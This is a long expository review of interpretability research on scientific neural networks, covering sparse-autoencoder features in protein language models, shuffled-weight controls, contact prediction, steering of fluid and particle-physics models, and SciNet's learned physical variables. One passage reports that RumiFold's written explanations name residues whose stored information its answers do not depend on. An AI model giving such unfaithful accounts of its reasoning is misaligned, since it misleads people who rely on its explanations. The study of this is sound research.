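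Shuffling residues one at a time is also a lenient test. Features and structural elements both tend to cover runs of neighbouring residues, and shuffling breaks up the feature's runs, so two unrelated patterns can look associated by comparison. Sliding the whole activation pattern along the chain would keep the runs intact and give a stricter test.

A feature that detects cysteine would also pass, because one of the methods looks for sequence motifs and a single letter is the simplest motif. The 87% to 95% may therefore include features that an untrained network would also produce.

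The geometry came from AlphaFold's predicted structures, so one network's output helps label another's features. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this potential circularity and checked a few proteins against experimental structures. They also retrained the classifiers on shuffled data for layer 4. This removed only about 0.3% of the significant features, so the classifiers' flexibility evidently doesn't explain the high coverage.

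### A protein model with shuffled weights

An SAE will find some structure in almost any activations, so researchers need to know what it finds in a network that has learned nothing. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, trained new SAEs on the shuffled model's activations and repeated the comparison with Swiss-Prot. No feature matched a biological concept, but hundreds strongly matched individual amino acids.

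A shuffled network still turns each amino acid into its own pattern of activations, and an SAE can pick out those patterns. The control therefore separates the effects of the input alphabet from those of training. It also shows that detectors for single amino acids were not enough to reach an F1 of 0.5 on any biological label in this dataset. Simon and Zou tried 20 SAE settings per layer for the real model and six for the shuffled one, which favored the real model, but this is unlikely to explain why the real model had thousands of matches and the shuffled one had none.

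Results from language models are less reassuring. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature from example texts, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature. For the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

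The random copies' features were simpler, though. They tended to respond to one or a few words in both early and late layers, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular words in later layers. In another control, the team gave each occurrence of a word its own random input, and scores fell to about chance. The random networks' high scores therefore seem to depend on detecting words, much as the shuffled protein model's features detected amino acids.

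A word detector is easy to describe because a single word can already be a meaningful concept, but a single amino acid is little help in telling whether a residue lies in a kinase domain. Heap and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where a knight fork doesn't correspond to one symbol in the record of a game. Earlier work on chess found SAEs much more informative on trained models than on random ones. Proteins are probably closer to chess than to language in this respect, which would explain why Simon and Zou's control gave such a clear result.

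### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they gave the dictionary random directions and let each one move only slightly during training. In others, they froze a random dictionary or encoder and trained the rest. These restricted SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones.

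| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits of the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A dictionary can therefore score well on all four measures even if training barely shaped its directions. Lu and colleagues' untrained dictionary did far worse, with only 1.1% of its features labelled, but the tests differ in at least two ways. Korznikov and colleagues still trained part of each SAE, and they used freely written descriptions, which can fit many patterns. Lu and colleagues required features to predict fixed labels on new proteins. The 1.1% figure is good evidence that random directions alone don't produce Lu and colleagues' matches. Training partly frozen SAEs on a protein model would test how much the matches depend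 on learning the right directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK type, which ESMC and RumiFold's researchers used, recovered 43% of the true directions. The other three, including the BatchTopK type used for Evo 2, recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the directions the SAEs recovered were among the most common.

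Real activations may not be built this way, so these percentages don't carry over directly to proteins. But they show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well from components other than the ones that make them up. So a feature with no label may be a by-product of the SAE, and a rare biological concept may have no feature even though the model represents it.

### Descriptions written by language models

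Curated labels are limited, so Simon and Zou also had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 randomly chosen features. For each feature, Claude received examples of proteins that activated it to different degrees, along with their database entries. It then used its description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, which means the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in a typical feature's activation.

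The prediction covered only the highest activation in each protein. Suppose a feature's maximum activations are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in five test proteins from one family, and 0 in five unrelated ones. The description "active in this family" might lead to a prediction of 0.7 for every family member and 0 for the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual values would be 0.96, even though the description omits which residues activate the feature and why some members activate it more than others.

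Claude could easily recognize family members in the test because the database entries it was given included protein names, families and functions. Simon and Zou also excluded features that strongly activated on too few proteins, so the median doesn't cover the rarest patterns.

The instructions were to write one sentence on "what biological feature or pattern" the activation detects, so every description was bound to be in biological terms. The same applies to ESMC's catalogue. Its agents checked their descriptions on new proteins, which rules out many bad ones, but coverage is 100% because they wrote a description for every feature. That figure doesn't measure how many features people can understand. Features from random language models also received descriptions that scored well, which is another reason for caution.

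How well Claude's description of a feature worked was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (a correlation of 0.11). Simon and Zou take this to mean that descriptions can characterize features the database misses. One such feature, for a type of helix built from six-residue repeats, had no Swiss-Prot label and occurred in proteins with varied functions. The correlation could also be weak because the description score concerns which proteins activate a feature, while the Swiss-Prot score concerns which residues do.

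A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public comments on new research, suggests testing whether features for functional sites change in related proteins that have lost the function. If a "catalytic site" feature stayed equally active in those proteins, "member of this family" would describe it better.

### Activations that the dictionary leaves out

The shares reported so far cover only the features an SAE found. An SAE doesn't fully reconstruct a model's activations, and a concept in the part it misses has no feature to label. The SAE for the final version of RumiFold left 9% of the variance unexplained. Setlur and colleagues' SAEs left about 8% in layers 2 and 4, and 4% in layer 6.

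The lower figure came with a description of each residue that was longer than the 320 activations it rebuilt, because the layer 6 SAE used an average of 727 active features per residue. The RumiFold SAEs used 64. A dictionary with hundreds of active features per residue is hard to read even when each feature has a label.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the remainder in language models. A linear formula applied to the original activations could predict roughly half of it, and this half appears to include ordinary features that a larger SAE would find. In the middle layers, the other part stayed about the same size when they used larger SAEs with the same number of active features. New SAEs trained on this remaining part produced features that were less interpretable. This part also affected the language model's predictions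 in proportion to its size, so it wasn't just noise that the model ignores.

For RumiFold, the variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct seems to matter little to at least one task. When Lu and colleagues replaced the stored values with the SAE's reconstruction, the F1 score of the model's Gene Ontology answers fell only from 0.781 to 0.774. But a small share of variance can still contain a rare concept, because a direction that is active on one residue in ten thousand adds very little to the total variance, even if it matters a great deal for that residue.

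*Weird features in protein LLMs*, a post by an independent researcher, gives examples of patterns that SAEs may split up or miss. The researcher compared the activations of ESM-C 300M at every pair of residues in a protein. In long helices, activations were similar at intervals of seven residues, or about two turns. An SAE would need a set of features to represent this cycle. The similarity also faded with distance along the helix, possibly because the directions representing the helix slowly rotate along the chain. SAEs look for fixed directions, so they would have difficulty representing this rotation.

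The author warns that such patterns can come from the input alone. If a program assigned a fixed set of random activations to each distinct sequence of six residues, a protein with two identical halves would show a clear repeated pattern even though the program had learned nothing. The helix pattern is hard for an SAE to capture, although a biologist can easily recognize it.

### What a search with human labels can find

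One objection to these results is that a search with human labels can only return human concepts, so a long list of familiar ones was inevitable. Researchers used labels to choose some of the SAEs, rank features and pick examples for display, and a language model described other features in human terms.

With the same database and threshold, individual neurons in ESM-2 matched at most 15 concepts per layer, and the shuffled model's features matched none. Even the trained model's SAE features matched only about a third of the 433 concepts in the best layer. Since features can fail to match the labels, the matches are evidence that training gave ESM-2 many directions that correspond to known biology.

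The objection is stronger when it concerns the features that didn't match. Two models could each have 2,000 labelled features out of 10,000, with the remaining 8,000 being finer parts of known structures in one model and patterns that no biologist could follow in the other. Both would have a labelled share of 20%, and a search with the existing labels couldn't distinguish them. Setlur and colleagues' geometric measurements widen the search because they don't depend on a database, but people chose those measurements too.

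### Why an unlabelled feature may be familiar

Many features lack a label because the databases are incomplete. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a major database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 in 2025, because finding each one takes laborious experiments. Simon and Zou found a group of three features that responded to sites in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. None matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although biologists know these enzymes well.

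Missing labels can hide even a perfect detector. Suppose that a feature activates at every site of a certain kind and nowhere else, but the database labels only a share *s* of those sites. The feature's recall is 1 and its precision appears to be *s*, so

F1 = 2s / (1 + s).

This exceeds 0.5 only if *s* is more than one third. If the database labels 30% of the sites, the detector scores 0.46, so it remains unlabelled. Lu and colleagues likewise treat their scores as lower bounds, because a missing annotation lowers a feature's score.

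Other unlabelled features may be artifacts of the SAE. They could be fragments of a larger pattern, near-copies of other features, or directions that help with reconstruction but match nothing the protein model represents. Training several SAEs from different random starting points would help identify these, since accidental directions are less likely to recur. An unlabelled feature would be a serious candidate for an alien abstraction if it kept recurring, specialists still couldn't explain it, and changing it altered the model's predictions.

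## Changing the model's internals to see whether it uses the concept

The matches between features and labels described so far are correlations, and only interventions can show whether a model uses the features. An invented network with four internal signals, A, B, C and D, illustrates what interventions can reveal. It outputs "binds zinc" whenever A + B + C is at least 1. In proteins that bind zinc, A, B and D equal 1 and C equals 0. In other proteins, all four equal 0.

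| Signal | Matches the label | Adding it to another protein produces "binds zinc" | Removing it from a zinc-binding protein changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| D | yes | no | no |
| A and B together | yes | yes | yes |

A probe could read the label perfectly from D, even though the network never uses D. Steering, or adding a signal, tests whether the signal is sufficient to produce an output. Adding C produces the output, even though C plays no part in the network's response to real proteins. Ablation, or removing a signal, tests whether the signal is necessary. Ablating A alone changes nothing because B still produces the answer, so someone who tested only A might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

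### How one residue affects predictions elsewhere

An intervention can be as simple as changing one letter of the input. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) uses such changes to extract contacts from ESM-2 without fitting anything to known structures. Its method, the categorical Jacobian, measures how much each residue affects the model's predictions at every other position.

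ESM-2 first processes the original sequence and outputs a score for each of the 20 amino acids at each position. The researchers then replace the first residue with each amino acid in turn, run the model again each time and subtract the original scores. They repeat this for every residue in the chain. Each entry in the result is

J(i, a, j, b) = (score of *b* at position *j* when position *i* is *a*) − (original score of *b* at position *j*).

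Every pair of positions now has a table of 20 × 20 = 400 changes. The researchers centre these tables by subtracting averages, combine the effect of *i* on *j* with that of *j* on *i*, and reduce each table to a single number:

S(i, j) = √(Σ J(i, a, j, b)²),

where the sum runs over all *a* and *b*. The average product correction described earlier then turns these numbers into a contact map.

In the invented hairpin family, nine in ten relatives with K at position 3 have E at position 12. Suppose a model has learned exactly these proportions, and consider only K and E. Changing position 3 from K to E lowers the predicted probability of E at position 12 from 90% to 10% and raises that of K from 10% to 90%. The scores are logarithmic, so they change as follows.

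| Position 3 becomes | Score of K at position 12 | Score of E at position 12 |
|---|---|---|
| K (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| E | +2.2 | −2.2 |

After centring, every entry is either 1.1 or −1.1, and the square root of the summed squares is 2.2. Position 11 is always T in this family, so changing position 3 doesn't affect the prediction for position 11, and the pair scores 0. The two residues with the high score are the ones that touch.

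A protein of 300 residues requires 6,000 altered sequences and yields 36 million numbers. The method has to replace whole amino acids because small changes to ESM-2's numerical input barely affected its output and gave worse contact maps.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,431 proteins. They counted residues as touching if they were within 10 ångströms and scored only the top L/2 long-range pairs, so the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier contact scores.

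| Source of the predicted contacts | Precision |
|---|---|
| Linear model fitted to aligned relatives | 0.67 |
| Categorical Jacobian of ESM-2 | 0.80 |
| ESM-2's contact head, trained on known structures | 0.87 |

ESM-2's predictions at one residue thus depend on which amino acids its contact partners are. The underlying 20 × 20 tables also resembled those of the linear model, and the resemblance grew with model size before levelling off. The method may work less well on some kinds of sequence, since *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* found it noisy on RNA models.

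### Stored pairings instead of folding physics

Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations for these dependencies. ESM-2 might have learned the physics of folding, stored the pairings for each protein family as a whole, or stored many smaller sets of pairings, each for two sequence segments that can occur in different families.

Earlier work had already found that ESM-2 predicts structure better for proteins with more relatives in its training data. This cast doubt on the physical explanation, because the forces that fold a protein don't depend on how many relatives it has in a database.

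Isoforms, different versions of a protein made from the same gene, gave a more direct test. One isoform of human myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two helices that normally pack against the rest. Losing them would expose water-repelling residues, so the shortened chain probably can't keep its usual shape. But ESMFold, which builds on ESM-2, predicted a structure that differed from the matching part of the full protein by only 0.81 ångströms. It made similar predictions for most of the 18 isoforms tested. The researchers had no laboratory measurements of these isoforms' shapes, so they inferred the errors from the exposed residues. AlphaFold2, which uses aligned sequences of related proteins, made the same kind of prediction.

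To distinguish between the other two explanations, the team masked all of a protein except two 11-residue segments that touch in the fold, then gradually revealed more of the sequence. Revealing residues next to the segments was roughly 2.5 to 3 times as effective as revealing residues at random. If ESM-2 had to identify the whole family, the two should have helped about equally. When the segments were more than 100 positions apart, ESM-2 recovered the contacts for half of the pairs once 30 residues beside each segment were visible.

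Recovery was often abrupt. In SusD, a starch-binding protein, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices when 13 residues beside each were visible, but predicted the complete contact when 14 were visible. Of the pairs that recovered, 64% to 82% (depending on how far apart the segments were) regained more than half of the contact signal from a single extra residue.

A rough calculation supports storage by segment. There are about 20,000 known protein families, with an assumed average length of 256 residues. Storing a 20 × 20 table for every pair of positions in every family would take about 260 billion numbers. If each residue has only about four partners worth storing, the total falls to about 4 billion, close to the size at which ESM-2 stops improving much (around 3 billion parameters). Sharing segments between families would reduce the total further.

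Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 looks up statistics for pairs of motifs, but they use "motif" broadly. Accounting for 90% of the abrupt recoveries took 85 to 94 visible residues in total, which might be enough to identify a protein family. They accept that their tests don't rule out knowledge of whole folds.

On this account, ESM-2 predicts contacts without computing which residues would end up close together in space. The statistics it uses are familiar to biologists because programs such as Gremlin also rely on them. The model appears to use a human concept, but not the one in the label.

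### Which features contact prediction depends on

Abrupt recovery also makes it easier to find the features responsible, because two almost identical inputs produce very different outputs. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues used such pairs to study two proteins in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. In the enzyme MetXA, revealing two more residues raised the contact recovery score from 0.02 to 0.58. In TOP2, an enzyme that untangles DNA, revealing four more raised it from 0.06 to 0.86.

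The researchers ran the model on the more complete input but gave one SAE feature, at one position, the value it had on the less complete input. The drop in the score measured how much the feature mattered there. They ranked more than ten million combinations of feature and position this way. Then they kept only the highest-ranked ones and set all the others to their values from the less complete input. Preserving 70% of the score took 2,401 combinations (0.022%) for MetXA and 1,801 (0.015%) for TOP2.

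In layer 4, many of the important features detected short patterns, such as a residue two places before an isoleucine. Later layers contained features for whole protein domains. The team traced the effects of individual short-pattern features through the network and found that part of each effect passed through the domain features. ESM-2 therefore seems to recognize a domain from several short patterns before predicting its contacts. This explanation gives protein families a larger role than Zhang and colleagues' does.

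Some of the domain features that mattered for MetXA normally detect domains that MetXA doesn't have. In layer 8, removing these features lowered the score by about 0.06, compared with 0.015 for features matching MetXA's own domain. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds. Alternatively, the features may respond to something more general that several domains share. Either way, a label such as "transketolase domain" describes where a feature is most active across many proteins but doesn't explain what it contributes for MetXA.

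The method also can't account for everything the model uses. For TOP2, the part of the layer 8 activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct was enough by itself to keep the score at 0.59. The results cover only two proteins, so it is unclear how typical they are.

Setlur and colleagues tested many more features in the smaller ESM-2 8M. They began with a layer 4 feature whose activity is best predicted by the distance along the chain between residues that are close in space. They weakened the feature in steps until it was completely removed, using the 20 proteins where it was most active. As they weakened it, the distance along the chain between residues in contact changed steadily in the predicted contact map.

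Setlur and colleagues then removed 200 features across 947 proteins and compared the effects with removing control features that were active about equally often. For a significant proportion of the 200, removal shifted the associated geometric quantity more than removing the controls did. This is evidence that such features influence predicted contacts. However, the researchers call the experiment preliminary, and ESM-2 8M has no component that turns the contacts into a full structure.

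### Steering a structure and silencing features

ESMFold predicts full structures, so researchers can use it to test whether a feature affects a protein's predicted shape. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* describes such a test. ESMFold normally uses activations from every layer of ESM-2, but the researchers kept only those from layer 36 so that they would need to edit only one layer. This didn't reduce accuracy on 17 test proteins, where the average error was 2.9 ångströms, compared with 3.1 for the unmodified system and 15.1 with all of ESM-2's activations removed.

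They chose an SAE feature that tracks hydrophobicity, the tendency of a residue to repel water. To steer the model, they added a multiple of the feature's dictionary direction *d* to the activations *h*:

h′ = h + α · d.

A negative α weakens the feature. With α = −0.275, myoglobin's water-exposed surface grew by 31.5%, from about 8,370 to 11,009 square ångströms, while the overall structure shifted by 2.76 ångströms. Water-repelling residues usually lie inside a protein, so making them seem less water-repelling should increase exposure. Steering randomly chosen features had little or no effect.

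The edited activations also changed which amino acids ESM-2 predicted, making the sequence more water-attracting. The surface still grew when the researchers gave ESMFold the correct sequence, so the edit affected the structure directly. However, the edited activations may have resembled those of a protein with more water-attracting residues. The feature would then represent a chemical property of amino acids, and its effect on the surface would come from how ESMFold normally handles such residues. The feature also does not simply control surface area. Steering in the other direction made the predicted sequence much more water-repelling but left the surface within 3% of its original size until the strongest setting, which enlarged it by 16%.

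*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) instead changed the protein and observed the features. It used laboratory experiments that measure how a protein's function changes under many mutations, each of which replaces one amino acid with another. Proteins lost more function in the laboratory when a mutation reduced the activity of a feature matched to a known concept, such as "ATP binding site", at more positions. In five sets of kinase experiments, the reductions were concentrated in subdomain IX, a region that kinases are known to need.

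The features had been matched to concepts without using any of these measurements. The features respond to damaging mutations, which suggests that they do more than identify the protein's family, since a single mutation doesn't change the family. But the study didn't edit the features, so it doesn't show that ESM-2's predictions depend on them.

### Removing and restoring an enzyme's active site

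Lu and colleagues combined both kinds of intervention in RumiFold. When RumiFold folds a protein, every layer stores two lists of numbers for each residue, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much attention each head gives the residue, and the value is the information the head then receives. The team calls these numbers the protein's memory, and they are RumiFold's only source of information about the protein when it answers a question.

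The researchers selected enzymes that they had held out of training and that RumiFold correctly identified as having "catalytic activity". They then carried out three steps:

1. **Mutate.** They replaced the annotated catalytic residues, along with two neighbours on each side, with alanine. RumiFold then processed the mutated protein from scratch.
2. **Restore.** They kept the mutated sequence but copied the original protein's memory back in at the catalytic residues.
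3. **Block.** They kept the restored memory but gave the heads that attend most to those residues the information they had received from the mutated protein.

The table shows how many of the 1,037 enzymes tested under every condition RumiFold still identified as catalytic.

| Condition | Identified as catalytic |
|---|---|
| Original protein | 100% |
| Catalytic residues mutated | 67% |
| Same number of random residues mutated | 97% |
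| Catalytic residues mutated, memory restored there | 96% |
| Catalytic residues mutated, memory restored elsewhere | 67% |
| Memory restored at catalytic residues, 32 reading heads blocked | 86% |
| Memory restored at catalytic residues, 256 reading heads blocked | 70% |
| Memory restored at catalytic residues, 256 random heads blocked | 93% |

Mutating the catalytic residues changed the model's answer for 339 enzymes. Restoring the model's memory (its attention keys and values) at those residues reversed 90% of these changes, while restoring only the values reversed 64% and restoring only the keys reversed 26%. Restoring the same amount of memory elsewhere had almost no effect, so the location matters. Blocking 256 of the model's 1,152 attention heads nearly cancelled the effect of restoring the memory, so the information reaches the answer mainly through those heads.

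For two thirds of the enzymes, the model's answer stayed the same when the catalytic residues were mutated. Lu and colleagues expected this for many of them, because a mutated enzyme still has the fold and family of an enzyme. The restored memory at the catalytic residues may also contain general evidence that the protein is an enzyme, as well as information about the active site, because every residue can attend to the whole protein during folding.

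A separate experiment shows that RumiFold does combine information from across the chain. The team limited how far each residue could attend during folding, then asked RumiFold about functions the proteins have. It recognized the function in 18% of cases when residues couldn't attend to each other at all, 62% with a limit of eight positions, and 85% with a limit of 32. With no limit, it recognized the function in every case.

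### Adding a function and failing to remove it

Lu and colleagues also looked for directions in the memory that represent particular functions. For each function, they averaged the memory values for proteins that have it and subtracted the average for proteins that don't. They then added this direction to the memories of about 2,600 proteins that lack the function and asked RumiFold what each protein does.

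Adding the direction for RNA binding made the model list that function for 76% of the proteins, compared with 46% for calcium binding and 9% for ATP binding, the lowest of the five functions tested. Random directions of the same size never produced the function. The edits were imprecise, though. Afterward, the model's answers included only 14% to 57% of the proteins' original functions, compared with 84% to 89% after a random edit.

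Removing a direction had much less effect. In a test with nine functions, the team removed the corresponding direction from the memories of 215 proteins whose function RumiFold had recognized. RumiFold still recognized the function in 88% of them. It must store this information in other ways too, much as B kept the invented network's answer unchanged when A was removed.

RumiFold is also poor at predicting the effect of single mutations. Of 699 mutations known to reduce or abolish a protein's activity, 12% changed the model's answer, compared with 7% of 475 mutations with no known effect on activity. A biologist's concept of an active site includes that one wrong residue can disable it, and RumiFold captures this only weakly.

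The results looked more promising for the human enzyme TMEM68. Experiments published in 2023 confirmed that its catalytic residue is a histidine at position 130. Lu and colleagues had excluded the protein and its close relatives from training on functional sites, but when RumiFold named the protein's function, this histidine still received 11% of the attention, more than any of the other 323 residues. Erasing the memory for this residue lowered the probability that the model answered "yes" to catalytic activity from 0.85 to 0.65, while erasing it for any of 24 control residues had no noticeable effect.

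The researchers chose this example, and it isn't representative. Across 369 enzymes, erasing the annotated active site affected the model's answer much less than erasing the residues that received the most attention. Attention was also no better at identifying active sites than a simple measure of how deeply each residue is buried.

RumiFold's written explanations can also be misleading. The model sometimes supports an answer by naming a residue, for example by stating that a particular cysteine binds zinc. When the team erased what the model had stored at the named residues, the model still made the same statement 93% of the time. Its explanation can therefore name the right residue without depending on that stored information.

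### Adding vortices to a simulation

The method of subtracting averages also works on physical simulations. The researchers behind *Physics Steering* studied Walrus, a model trained to predict how simulated fluids and other systems change over time. They began with shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds and may curl into vortices. They collected Walrus's activations for simulations with vortices and for smooth ones, put them on a common scale and computed

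Δ = (average activations with vortices) − (average activations without).

Suppose a model has only two activations per simulation. Three simulations with vortices give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), which average (5, 2). Three smooth ones give (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference, Δ, is (3, 0). The second activation cancels out because it varies for reasons unrelated to vortices. If the two groups had also differed in some other way, such as their average pressure, it would not have cancelled, and Δ would have mixed the two properties.

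To steer Walrus, the researchers added or subtracted a multiple of Δ at the last layer before the output, then rescaled the activations to their original overall size. Subtracting Δ turned a flow with two vortices into a smooth one. This alone is weak evidence because Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, so an edit that suppressed all change would also keep a flow in its smooth initial state. Adding Δ to a smooth flow was a better test, and it produced vortices that became stronger as the multiple increased.

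The same method gave a direction for diffusion, using simulations with the same viscosity but a fifty-fold difference in how quickly a substance spreads through the fluid. Adding this direction blurred the boundary between the fluid layers, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. A third direction, based on simulations sampled at different frame rates, made vortices form earlier or later.

The researchers then averaged the vortex direction from shear flow over all locations, which removed information about where the original vortices were, and applied it to other systems. In a fluid heated from below, adding it made the rising and sinking currents appear earlier and grow larger. In a simulation of colliding gases, it added rotating structures, especially along shock fronts, where vortices would be expected. Most surprisingly, it turned moving spots into spirals in a simulation of two reacting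 chemicals, which has no flowing fluid and therefore no vortices.

*Physics Steering* suggests that Walrus has learned an abstract representation of rotation. This would be broader than vorticity, the physicist's measure of a flow's local rotation, which isn't defined for chemical concentrations. The edit may instead have pushed the model towards a pattern it had already seen, since the same chemical system naturally forms spirals under other conditions.

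It is also unclear whether the steered simulations obey the laws of physics. Removing a vortex should flatten the pressure pattern, but when the researchers kept location information and subtracted the vortex direction from a shear flow, the pattern inverted. Flows far from forming a vortex needed such strong steering that their pressure and velocity became unrealistic. The researchers judged most of these results by eye, so a numerical test of whether the steered flows conserve mass and momentum would help.

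### Moving the Z boson

Particle physics allows a more precise test because researchers can calculate the relevant quantity from a model's output. In *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) studied ShellFlow, a network with about 3 million parameters that generates particle collisions. It was trained on roughly 825 million real events from the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider.

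Some collisions briefly create a Z boson, which can decay into two muons, heavier relatives of the electron. Physicists recover its mass from the muons' energies *E* and momenta **p**:

m² ≈ 2(E₁E₂ − **p**₁ · **p**₂).

If two muons fly apart in opposite directions with 45.6 GeV each, for example, *m* is 91.2 GeV, which is the mass of the Z boson. In a large sample of muon pairs, the Z boson appears as a peak near 91 GeV. Two lighter particles, the J/ψ and the Υ, produce peaks near 3.1 and 9.5 GeV. ShellFlow was not given labels showing which particle each muon came from, but part of its training objective rewarded it for reproducing the combined masses of groups of particles, so people did supply the idea that this quantity matters.

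Subtracting average activations, as in *Physics Steering*, changed the generated masses in ways that made no physical sense. A direction found with a linear probe did no better. The team instead calculated, for each muon pair, how a small change in the activations would alter the pair's mass. It then searched for the direction with the highest value of

selectivity = (effect on Z pairs) / (effect on Z pairs + effect on all other pairs),

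where "effect" is the average squared alignment between the direction and these calculated changes. A direction with an effect of 0.9 on both groups has a selectivity of only 0.5. One with effects of 0.5 and 0.05 scores 0.91 and would be preferred, even though it moves the Z boson less.

Adding or subtracting the chosen direction moved the Z peak to roughly 105 or 80 GeV. The number of muon pairs with masses below 60 GeV changed by less than 4% on average. The muons' momenta shifted along with the peak, as the physics of the decay requires. Random directions of the same size left the Z boson's mass between 89 and 92 GeV and disturbed the other masses more. The peak also broadened as it moved, so the edit didn't change the mass alone.

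The team built the direction to change the mass, so it is unsurprising that it does. They also applied the method to masses from about 30 to 37 GeV, a range that contains no particle, and found a direction that steered pairs in that range about half as strongly. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that ShellFlow represents the Z boson as such.

Ablation gave better evidence. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues set the activations along the Z direction to their average value for every muon pair. This broadened the Z peak by about 18%, compared with 1% to 4% for random directions, and barely changed the rest of the spectrum. Ablating the direction for the range without a particle had no effect. ShellFlow evidently uses the Z direction to sharpen the peak, but can still generate the peak without that direction.

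### Control over an output and the scientist's concept

Steering shows that a direction is enough to change an output in a particular way. Showing that the model needs the concept is harder, because the model may store the same information in several places. Removing one direction can then have little effect, as in RumiFold, while removing many at once may damage the model so much that its answers change for unrelated reasons. A convincing test would remove everything from which a probe can read the concept, then check that the model fails at tasks that require the concept but still performs well at others.

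A direction that passed both tests might still not represent the scientist's concept. A model could pass them by tracking only which positions vary together, without representing the distance between residues. We can distinguish these possibilities only in cases where they lead to different predictions. The shortened myoglobin was such a case, because its sequence contained the usual pairings but was unlikely to fold in the usual way.

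The Z boson allows a similar test because it also decays into pairs of electrons, which form a peak at the same mass as the muon pairs. If ShellFlow represents the particle itself, a direction found using only muons might also move the electron peak when applied to electrons. If it moves only the muon peak, the direction more likely represents a pattern in muon pairs near 91 GeV.

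## Physics experiments where the right variables are known in advance

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a good model of proteins or DNA should contain, and the researchers who steered Walrus judged its vortices mostly by eye. Simple mechanical systems allow a stricter comparison because physicists know their state variables, the smallest set of numbers that determines what a system will do next. For a pendulum, these are usually its angle and how fast the angle is changing. Researchers can check the internal variables of a network trained on observations of a pendulum against this complete list. Such systems are far simpler than a cell, but they make it easier to see which results come from the data and which from the researchers' own choices.

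### SciNet's narrow middle layer

Iten, Metger and colleagues modelled their neural network, SciNet, on how a physicist works (*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, 2020; first described in 2018). A physicist who watches a particle moving at constant speed can reduce the observations to a starting position and a speed, then use those two numbers to predict the particle's position at any later time.

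SciNet's encoder turns the observations into a few numbers, one for each neuron in a narrow middle layer. A decoder receives these numbers together with a question, such as a time, and outputs an answer. Training compares this answer with the correct one and adjusts both parts. The decoder never receives the observations, so the middle neurons must carry all the information it needs about them. Researchers can plot the values of these neurons against the textbook variables.

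In one test, SciNet received 50 positions of a damped pendulum, whose swings gradually die away. Each pendulum had its own spring constant, which sets how fast it swings, and its own damping factor. After training, one of SciNet's three middle neurons tracked the damping factor almost linearly, another tracked the spring constant, and the third stayed nearly constant. The predicted positions were off by less than 2% of the initial swing. In another test, two particles collided, and SciNet's single middle neuron stored their total angular momentum, which the collision leaves unchanged. All the data came from simulations.

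Damping and spring constant separated cleanly partly because of choices Iten and colleagues made. They trained the middle neurons to be statistically independent of each other, and they varied the two quantities independently in the data. They write that what makes a good representation is "not a property of a physical system, but a choice".

The number of variables is less open to choice. Iten and colleagues proved that, with a smooth decoder, the middle layer needs at least *n* neurons if the questions can reveal *n* independent quantities. Without smoothness, one neuron would always be enough, because a single number can hold the digits of several others. For example, 0.12 and 0.34 can be interleaved as 0.1324. A smooth decoder can't separate them again, because its output would have to change sharply in response to tiny changes in the combined number. When SciNet learned to predict measurements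 on quantum systems, its error fell sharply once it had two neurons for one qubit and six for two qubits, the numbers given by quantum theory.

### The planets as seen from Earth

In the solar system experiment, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth at one moment and had to predict them week by week, up to 50 weeks ahead. The researchers gave SciNet two middle neurons and simulated 3,665 weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime, using circular orbits.

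Let φE and φM be the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. They grow steadily, by about 6.9 and 3.7 degrees a week. From Earth, the Sun's direction is θS = φE + 180°. The direction of Mars is

θM = atan2(1.52 · sin φM − sin φE, 1.52 · cos φM − cos φE),

where atan2(*y*, *x*) is the direction of the point (*x*, *y*), and 1.52 is the radius of Mars's orbit divided by that of Earth's. The table starts with Earth directly between the Sun and Mars.

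| Week | Earth from Sun | Mars from Sun | Sun from Earth | Mars from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0° | 0.0° | 180.0° | 0.0° |
| 1 | 6.9° | 3.7° | 186.9° | −2.5° |
| 10 | 69.0° | 36.7° | 249.0° | −1.7° |
| 11 | 75.9° | 40.4° | 255.9° | 0.9° |

From Earth, Mars appears to move backwards by 2.5 degrees in the first week and forwards by 2.6 degrees in the eleventh. The angles seen from the Sun change by the same amount every week.

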